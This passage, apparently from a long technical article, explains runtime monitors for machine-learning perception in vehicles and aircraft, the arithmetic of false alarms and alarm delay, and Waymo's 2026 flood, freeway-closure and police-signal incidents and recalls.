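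Agreement in the first row doesn't guarantee that the network is right. The survey also marks regions inside M, labelled B, where the model or its training leaves gaps. For example, the training settings with the best overall score may fail to teach the network one particular sign. Both checks then pass even though the network misreads the sign. Detecting this requires a third kind of monitor that examines the network's internal values or its answers.

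### Three monitors on one runway detector

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April 2026, compares all three kinds of monitor on the same aviation task, finding the runway in images taken during a landing approach. The task is performed by a small version of YOLOv5, the type of network that SMIRK uses. The researchers trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all inside the ODD, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

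Under the written ODD, the runway must have distinctive markings, the aircraft must be inside the approach cone of exactly one runway, nothing may hide the runway, and the landing must take place in clear daylight and good weather. The cone limits six quantities, including distance (0.08 to 3 nautical miles) and roll (at most 10 degrees to either side).

- **The ODD monitor** compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of the cone.
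- **The out-of-distribution monitor** computed four properties of each image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejected the image if any of them was extreme by the standard of the training set.
- **The out-of-model-scope monitor** recorded the ranges of the network's last-layer values for correct detections and rejected detections whose values lay outside those ranges.

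An answer counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that didn't match the true one closely enough. The researchers then measured the share of all images where the network was wrong and the monitor rejected its answer, the share where it was wrong and the monitor accepted its answer, and the share where it was right and the monitor rejected its answer. The last column of the table is calculated from the first and third.

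| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Right, rejected | Share of rejections where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

The monitors complement each other, since the gains from each nearly add up. Together they stopped about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and the network had been right on three out of four of those. If images had been rejected at random, the network would have been wrong on 20% of the rejected ones. The ODD monitor and the out-of-distribution monitor did hardly better than that on these images.

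The low figure reflects the network's errors, not a malfunction in the ODD monitor. The monitor's job was to reject images outside the cone, and because it had exact positions, it presumably identified them all. The network was wrong in 22.4% of the images outside the cone and 19.6% of those inside, so leaving the written domain made little difference to it. The cone may still matter to the aircraft for other reasons, but it was a poor guide to where this network fails.

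In a second experiment, the researchers altered the same test images to imitate faults and bad weather at three levels of severity. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not react to the changes. The table shows two of the five alterations, and its last column gives the total of right and wrong answers that the out-of-distribution monitor rejected.

| Test images | Network wrong | Out-of-distribution monitor rejects |
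|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% |
| Fog, light | 24.2% | 40.0% |
| Fog, medium | 26.1% | 78.6% |
| Fog, heavy | 29.3% | 94.7% |
| Frosted blur, light | 27.2% | 19.6% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 19.4% |
| Frosted blur, heavy | 40.7% | 71.7% |

Fog is outside the written ODD, so every foggy image is a departure. By that standard, the monitor missed 60% of the departures in light fog, 21% in medium fog and 5% in heavy fog. Judged by the network's errors, the monitor was far too strict, because the network still found the runway in 71% of the images with heavy fog. The right standard depends on whether the goal is to enforce the written ODD or to prevent mistakes.

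The out-of-model-scope monitor had done best on the unaltered images but was weak here. With the heaviest added noise, the network was wrong in 82% of images, and the monitor rejected fewer than 6% of those errors. Whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the internal values the monitor relies on. The researchers therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and applying the monitor to the rest.

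They conclude that these monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. The figures come from synthetic images, a small network and a deliberately simple input check, so better monitors may do better. The figures also don't transfer directly to cars. An aircraft on approach has to detect one runway, whose shape and position are highly constrained. Road scenes are more varied, so the same methods are unlikely to perform better there.

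### Why most alarms can be false

Even a monitor with low error rates can be wrong in most of its alarms if departures are rare. Suppose a car spends 1% of its driving time outside its domain, and its monitor catches 95% of that time and raises false alarms during 2% of the rest. In 10,000 minutes of driving:

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 198 | 293 |
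| No alarm | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The alarm is correct in 95 of the 293 minutes when it sounds, or 32%. Silence is much more reliable, since the car is outside its domain in only 5 of the 9,707 minutes without an alarm.

A better detection rate hardly changes this. Even if the monitor caught every departure, 34% of its alarms would be right. Lowering the false-alarm rate has a much larger effect. Half of the alarms would be right if that rate fell from 2% to just under 1%, and nine in ten would be right if it fell to about 0.1%.

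The share of alarms that are right also depends on how much time the car spends outside its domain. With the same monitor, 84% of alarms would be right if the car spent 10% of its time outside, but only about 5% if it spent 0.1%. Alarms are therefore more likely to be right for a limit that the weather exceeds every week than for one that covers a rare hazard. For events like Koopman's, each of which testers will probably never see, nearly every alarm would be false unless the monitor hardly ever raised one without cause.

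Combining two monitors can reduce missed departures or false alarms, but it increases the other. For two monitors with these rates and independent errors, accepting an alarm from either catches 99.75% of departures, but only 20% of alarms are right. Requiring both to agree makes 96% of alarms right, but misses almost 10% of departures. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because fog or a dirty windscreen can mislead both monitors at once.

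The consequences of a false alarm depend on what the car does next. At Level 3 it asks a person to take over, and someone who finds two out of three requests pointless may respond more slowly to the next one. A Level 4 car may stop, which isn't always harmless, as the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco show. False alarms do less harm if the response is mild, such as slowing down, so a developer can then use a more sensitive monitor.

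Testers can estimate the 95% detection rate in this example only from drives outside the domain, which developers have less reason to record. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 staged departures, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 2% to 11%. That range covers only the kinds of departure that testers thought to stage.

### Delay

An alarm has to be early as well as correct. Cluitmans reports a separate late-alarm rate and explains why in his discussion of the violation rate. A monitor may raise the alarm the intended d steps before the collision, and the car may brake and still hit the parked vehicle. In a table of misses and false alarms, that would count as a success.

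The horizon therefore has to cover the whole response. At 4 m/s², the highest deceleration that R157's minimum risk manoeuvre should aim for, a car takes 4.2 seconds to stop from 60 km/h, 6.6 seconds from 95 km/h and 9 seconds from 130 km/h. Ríos Insua and colleagues use a five-second forecast in their example, which is long enough only for the stop from 60 km/h. If the car first gives a driver R157's ten seconds to take over, five seconds is too short at all three speeds. They say that the horizon should cover at least the driver's reaction time and a safety buffer, but a longer forecast is less certain. In the rain example, doubling the horizon to ten seconds raises the variance from 1.0 to 1.8, and the standard warning then starts at 5.9 mm/h instead of 6.3.

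Developers can also reduce false alarms by accepting a longer delay. Suppose a monitor takes one reading per second and the car reacts only after three alarms in a row. If the readings were independent, a 2% false-alarm rate would fall to 0.0008%, while the chance of three correct alarms in the first three seconds of a departure would be 86%. At 95 km/h, the car would travel 79 metres in those three seconds. Successive readings are not independent, because a shadow that causes a false alarm now will probably still cause one a second later, so the same delay reduces false alarms by less than this calculation suggests.

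The motorway feature in J3016 makes the same trade-off when it drives on through a short stretch of faded lane lines. Waiting to see whether the lines return prevents needless handovers but leaves the driver less time to respond.

### Attributes the vehicle cannot measure

A specification can include limits that the vehicle cannot check. Shakeri's example is smoke, for which a vehicle may have no detector. If the specification doesn't mention smoke, his permissive assumption allows any amount of it. If the specification excludes smoke, the monitor has no value to compare with the limit, so the formula cannot be evaluated.

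The landing system has the same problem with most of its ODD. Its monitor checked only one of the four conditions, the approach cone. The data contained no information about weather or light, so the monitor could not detect whether the aircraft met the condition that excludes fog.

Developers can fill such a gap by adding a sensor, as Mercedes-Benz did with the moisture sensor in the wheel arches. They can also use an outside source, such as a weather service or a dispatcher, although a forecast for the town may miss a shower on one street. Or they can use a related condition that the vehicle does measure. For example, a shuttle that can't detect ice could refuse to run below 3 °C. It would then stay parked on many cold, dry mornings, and it could still drive onto ice on a shaded bridge if its thermometer was in the sun.

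Checking the input is also an indirect way to detect a departure from the operational design domain. In the landing experiment, only the out-of-distribution monitor reacted strongly to fog, because fog changes the contrast and edges of an image. It would also react to a pale runway under a white sky, and its alert wouldn't show the pilot which of the two had caused it.

The hardest attributes to find a substitute for are those that describe what is on the road, such as the robotaxi's exclusion of processions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* notes that developers mostly use machine learning where nobody can specify the operating domain well enough, and a rule-based monitor needs that specification.

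### When the failing sensor has to report the failure

A departure is hardest to detect when it disables the sensor needed to detect it. When a low sun blinds the camera, for example, camera-only software such as Tesla's has to detect this from the camera's own images. NHTSA's investigation of the crashes in glare and dust concerns this weakness.

A drastic failure is easy to detect because a black or completely blurred image looks like nothing in the training data. In the landing experiment, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image with medium or heavy defocus blur. A less obvious fault can leave an image looking normal but too poor to use, as with the frosted blur in the table above. At medium severity, frosted blur almost doubled the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected 19.4% of the images, about the same share as under normal conditions.

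The restricted operational domain has the same weakness. Its manager can shrink the domain only if a health monitor has found the fault, and a camera with a thin film of dirt may pass every electronic test. The car's speed limit then stays the same even though its vision is impaired.

An independent instrument avoids this circularity, provided that the same condition doesn't impair it too. A radar can detect a vehicle ahead that the camera has lost in the glare, and the disagreement shows that one of them is wrong. This works for obstacles but less well for reading signs or lane markings, where, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches*, there is no straightforward alternative to a neural network that interprets images.

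The vehicle can also test itself. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal by Koopman and others for occasional "self-characterization" manoeuvres that check what the vehicle can still do. For example, a car could brake gently on an empty stretch of road to test the grip of its tyres. If it slows at 2 m/s² without slipping, the friction coefficient is at least 0.2. This rules out the ice in the earlier braking example but doesn't show whether the tyres have enough grip for an emergency stop.

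A similar test for a camera might use the map. If the map shows a road sign 100 metres ahead and the camera detects it only at 40 metres, the view is worse than it should be, whatever the reason. But road signs are conspicuous by design, so a camera that still detects them on time may already be missing a pedestrian in a dark coat.

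## Waymo: a domain that expands and is cut back

A robotaxi company owns its fleet, so besides using monitors inside its cars, it can choose which trips to accept and call every vehicle off the road when a storm approaches. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a robotaxi service in the United States with driverless Level 4 cars. In 2026 it opened in new cities but also had to shrink its domain several times.

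### How Waymo sets the limits

In the recall reports it files with NHTSA, Waymo calls its limits the "approved scope of operation". It changes this scope through weather-related controls and the maps its cars use, so it can exclude a road entirely or only when it might flood. It can also exclude a whole type of road, such as freeways, or reduce the number of cars in service. A carmaker sells its cars once they are approved under R157, but Waymo can change the domain of its whole fleet within a day.

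Waymo usually widens the domain one city and one group of riders at a time. It launched in San Antonio, Texas, in late February 2026 and added the airport in April. After a long pause because of flooding, its cars drove for a few weeks without customers before riders could join a waiting list, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). On 14 October Waymo opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. Its announcement, *From the road* (2026), reports hundreds of thousands of riders in the three cities since they opened earlier that year. The San Antonio service area runs from the King William district to Wurzbach Parkway and includes downtown and the airport, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

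Waymo has published general descriptions of how it uses hazard analysis, simulation, closed-course tests and driving on public roads to decide that a system is ready, but they don't state what results a system must achieve in a particular city. The recall reports show more clearly who can reverse an expansion. A Field Safety Committee reviews incidents and can restrict driving immediately, and a Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall.

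Regulators can also cut back the domain. By late November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo had stopped using freeways in every state. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo had opened in Denver in September but was still testing its cars in snow. Waymo also suspended its entire San Francisco Bay Area service on 23 November because of forecast storms.

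### Cars in floodwater

ISO's taxonomy lists flooding as a road-surface condition, so a developer can exclude it in one line. Waymo's experience shows how much work it takes to enforce that exclusion.

On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo entered high water at McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive in San Antonio and had to be pulled out, according to Traffic Technology Today. On 20 April, another empty car came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, both rated a "considerable" threat (FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*). The car detected water that it might not be able to cross. It slowed down but kept going, and the flood swept it away.

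In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said the defect was that the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a potentially untraversable flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The failure was therefore in how the car responded after detecting the water. Waymo doesn't explain why the type of road mattered, but perhaps the software also treated stopping in a fast lane as a hazard.

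Waymo restricted the fleet on the day of the incident, using weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions with an elevated risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. On 24 April its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles able to drive without a person. No car had to visit a workshop, because Waymo had already applied the new limits remotely. These limits were only interim, and NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and required an amended report describing one.

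The interim remedy kept cars away from likely floods but did not change how the software responded to water, so a car that still encountered a flood could make the same mistake.

On 20 May, one month after the San Antonio incident, a downpour and blocked drains flooded parts of Atlanta, and an empty Waymo became stuck in standing water. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory, and before the company's own operational triggers could take effect (FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). The flood also submerged several ordinary cars, so human drivers had misjudged it as well.

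Waymo said that one car needed recovery and that the water "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others. One of those carried Rachael Knudsen, a videographer whose usual 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) tells her story:

- The car tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. A customer service agent had to reverse it out.
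- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, stopped for 5 to 10 minutes and got out by itself.
- Under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, although cars were moving more easily through the shallower water on the left. An agent reversed it again.

This is one passenger's account, but the second event differs from the one in San Antonio. If the car entered the water at normal speed, it either failed to detect it or judged it harmless. The fallback can fail for the same reason as the driving, as it did in the church car park, because a car that can't judge water also can't choose a dry place to stop.

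Waymo suspended service in five cities that May: Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. It later audited places likely to flood. By the time it returned to San Antonio in September, it had adjusted its alerts to react faster to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and reroute the car. These changes seem to be all or a large part of the permanent remedy. They went beyond the interim limits by changing what the car itself could do.

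### The November storm

On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain, nearly 90% of its November average and the most for that date since 1918. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo had watched the storm for hours and put fewer cars on the road, but did not stop the service until after 11 a.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. One blocked the lane with the least water at Oak and Cole Streets. Another stopped at a flooded intersection with a passenger aboard, and Waymo's staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely to the right-hand lane.

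Several of the reported cars had stopped and stayed where they were. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the robotaxis as seemingly unable or unwilling to drive through water. The new software may have replaced some dangerous errors with obstructive ones, which would be better for passengers, but news reports and videos of a few cars aren't enough to show that it did.

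Waymo resumed service the next day, then stopped it again at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms arrived. It wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads." On the 18th it had reduced the fleet and waited to see how bad the roads became, but this time it acted on the forecast alone.

### Closed freeways

Waymo opened freeway trips in three cities in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Road crews close freeway lanes, and in 2026 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into the closed parts, even though a freeway looks like a simple domain, much like the roads that R157 permits.

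| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What the cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Passed ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Drove between the cones that closed a lane | Restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated their software |
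| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Reviewed the incidents |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Left freeways in all states after California's ban, then filed another recall |

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the spring incidents happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, the car presumably detected the cones but drove between them to avoid something else. A passenger quoted in SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) wrote that the car "blasted through cones", swerved around lorries and sped away from the police.

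The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them above other hazards, and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information on planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help. It told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but it only announced on 30 July that freeway service was returning, first in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without customers.

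Eleven more incidents followed between 1 October and 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to overtake police cars forming a rolling roadblock, a line of vehicles that slows the traffic behind it, and briefly drove on the hard shoulder. On 17 November the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driving on freeways elsewhere too. It filed a recall on 19 November and announced it the next day. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that this recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and that withdrawing from freeways was the only remedy so far.

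These counts alone don't show whether the June software made entries into closed lanes rarer. That comparison would also require the number of freeway miles Waymo's cars drove before and after the update. The fleet had also grown by about 18% since the flood recall. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury.

The clustering of these errors is a separate concern. Five cars made the error in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May, and three on 9 November. If a human driver misreads a closure, the next driver may well read it correctly, but cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so a fleet can repeat an error several times before its operator reacts.

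### Police officers, school buses and dark traffic lights

Waymo filed a second recall of the same 4,488 vehicles on 19 November because of a crash on 8 May at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

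The car had recognised the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. A human driver assumes an officer hidden by a passing van still wants the traffic to wait. Waymo began sending out corrected software in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

An earlier recall followed the same pattern. In December 2025 Waymo reported that its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then sometimes set off again before the bus had switched its lights off or folded in its stop arm (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025)). Waymo had already updated the software, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it was examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the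 update.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went out over a large area and robotaxis stopped in intersections. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. Each car was in a familiar situation, but Waymo said the outage caused a surge of these requests and its staff answered some of them late.

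Large events can cause similar trouble. Disabled Waymos probably contributed to severe congestion on 4 July 2026, and the mayor afterwards asked state regulators for rules on how robotaxis should operate during big events and emergencies.

### Outside, unforeseen or mishandled

A failure can happen outside the domain, or inside it, either because of something the developers did not foresee or because the car recognised a hazard but responded wrongly. The right fix depends on which of these happened.

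| Incident | Best classification | Why someone might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| San Antonio flood, 20 April | Recognised and wrongly handled | Flood warnings were in effect, so a more careful domain would have excluded the street |
| Atlanta flood, 20 May | Outside the domain, but undetected | No trigger had fired, so Waymo's own controls still allowed driving |
| San Francisco flood, 18 November | Recognised but badly handled, in at least some cars | Waymo was still operating, but flooded streets may have been outside its written limits |
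| Phoenix ramp closures, April | Inside the domain and not recognised | A closed road is arguably outside every car's domain |
| Bay Area lane closures, 18 May | Partly missed, partly mishandled | Waymo's "and/or" leaves the shares open |
| Closed lanes, October and November | Inside the domain and already known | Waymo had reported a remedy for a very similar fault |
| Hidden police officer, 8 May | Recognised and wrongly handled | The moment when the officer disappeared may have been unforeseen |
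| Power cut, December 2025 | Inside the domain but unforeseen in scale | Waymo had planned for dark signals, and asking for help was part of the design |

The Atlanta case is the hardest, because Waymo's limits exist both in writing and as a set of controls. The written remedy excludes conditions that present an elevated risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. Atlanta's fast roads met that description once the drains had blocked, so by the written limit the cars using them were outside the domain and the monitoring was too slow. The controls are alerts, triggers and maps, and none of these had excluded those streets, so by the controls the cars were inside the domain and the domain was too wide. On the first reading, the repair is quicker detection of rain. On the second, it is stricter limits on every rainy day.

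The Phoenix case does not fit any of the three categories well. Waymo foresaw roadworks, as every developer does, but its cars failed to read the signs. Excluding closed ramps from the domain would not help, because the car would still have to recognise them, just as it has to recognise processions.

Floods, roadworks, school buses and police officers were all on the published lists years before 2026. Nearly all of these incidents involved hazards that someone had already thought of. That is weaker evidence against Koopman's worry about rare events than it seems, because a company recalls a fleet when it finds a pattern. A hazard that affects one car once may not appear in the recall reports.

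### Crashes per mile

Waymo argues that its cars are safe because they crash far less often than human drivers do. By May 2026 they had driven 170 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo's own data showed them to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. That is about 92% fewer such crashes per mile. Rivers cites a later Waymo claim of 95% fewer serious crashes.

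Such a comparison depends on which human crash rate is used. Suppose people crash twice per million miles on a city's busy streets and 0.5 times on its quiet ones, and drive the same number of miles on each, so the city average is 1.25. A robotaxi service that does 90% of its driving on busy streets should be compared with a human rate of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.85. If its own rate is 0.37, it has 70% fewer crashes than the city average but 80% fewer than people driving the same mix of streets. Using the city average understates the benefit here, but would overstate it for a service that kept to quiet streets.

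Waymo's researchers have done much of this matching themselves. In comparisons published up to 2025, they used police-reported crashes from the counties where Waymo operated, selected comparable vehicles and roads, and gave more weight to the areas where the robotaxis drove most. They also adjusted for injury crashes not reported to the police. The method is sound in outline, and others can check part of the work because the underlying crash reports go to NHTSA. But Waymo was assessing its own vehicles and supplied the mileage.

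Weather is harder to match, and it matters more when the domain has weather limits. If 3% of human driving is in severe storms, at five times the fair-weather crash rate, the human average is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 5 = 1.12 times the fair-weather rate. A fleet that parked during storms and was otherwise as safe as human drivers would then appear 11% safer. An error of this size could not produce a difference of 92% or 95%. Even with generous allowances for mismatched conditions, Waymo's cars probably crash much less often than human drivers in the places and conditions where they operate.

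The figures are less informative about deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 170 million miles of average driving would lead to about two deaths. A fleet no safer than average would still have a 13% chance of driving that far without a death. Over the same distance, it would have an 18% chance of never meeting a particular kind of event that occurs on average once per 100 million miles, and Koopman's argument concerns much rarer kinds.

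Crash rates also leave out most of what went wrong in 2026. They exclude seven cars driving between cones on a freeway, if the cars hit nothing, and stopped cars that hold up fire engines. They may also exclude an empty car that is swept away, depending on how the analyst counts damage. They do include low-speed impacts, such as when a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January. Engadget's *Waymos in Atlanta and San Antonio keep driving into flooded roads* reports that the company said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries.

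A fleet can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous fault in a situation that seldom comes up. Good results on ordinary streets don't protect road workers behind the cones from such a fault. The average also covers the domain only as it was when the cars drove those miles, so it is weak evidence about freeways, where Waymo had only recently begun to carry customers, and about snow in Denver.

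### Narrowing the domain as a repair

Waymo repeatedly responded to an incident by withdrawing from the conditions in which it happened. The main advantage is speed, which matters because cars shouldn't keep running in a known danger while engineers work on a fix. Waymo applied its flood limits to the whole fleet on the day the car was swept away, whereas cars with better flood detection didn't return to customers in San Antonio until September. In May it restricted freeway driving the day after the seven incidents, and it began installing the new software four weeks later.

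Cutting back the domain also requires much less evidence than changing the software. Engineers who alter how a car weighs cones against other hazards have to check that they haven't made something else worse. If they take the car off freeways, they know it won't enter a freeway construction zone, whatever the software would have done there.

But narrowing the domain works only for conditions that someone can check in advance, such as "no freeways", not for "no police officers directing traffic". After the crash on 8 May, Waymo's cars kept driving on city streets, and the company finished the software repair six months later. The school buses pose the same problem, although Waymo could avoid some of them by staying away from schools at certain hours.

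Flooding lies between these cases. A company can't check in advance whether a street will flood, so Waymo based its limits on rain, alerts and maps. These limits didn't take its cars off the streets before the Atlanta flood, and limits strict enough to do so would also have taken them off before many storms that caused no flooding.

Cutting back the domain also affects people outside Waymo. In May 2026 Waymo provided over half a million trips a week, or about 71,000 a day. If the Bay Area accounted for a fifth of them, a one-day suspension there would cancel some 14,000 trips. Many of those passengers would still travel during the storm, in cars with human drivers. Knudsen finished her journey in an Uber. If Waymo's crash figures are right, some would be at greater risk than in a robotaxi on a street that did not flood. Leaving the freeways also moves driving onto city streets, which have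 more intersections and pedestrians.

Withdrawal also stops the cars from collecting data on the conditions they avoid. If they never drive in heavy rain, the company must gather the evidence for a return some other way, such as with test drivers or in simulation. The freeway record shows that this evidence can mislead. Waymo restricted freeway driving twice in the spring and reopened it after improvements each time, but by November its cars were entering closed lanes again, and the regulator imposed the next restriction.

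A company can only exclude a hazard that it has identified, and Waymo usually added limits after an incident. The restrictions that followed the Phoenix incidents dealt with planned closures and signs on ramps. In May the Bay Area cars drove between cones from the neighbouring lane, so better information about closed ramps would not have been enough to prevent this. The rolling roadblock in November had neither cones nor signs.

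The *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. The weather controls would not take effect on a dry day, and the changed maps would help only if the flood was on a road that Waymo had already marked. Otherwise, the car would have to recognise the water and stop by itself, which the car in San Antonio failed to do.
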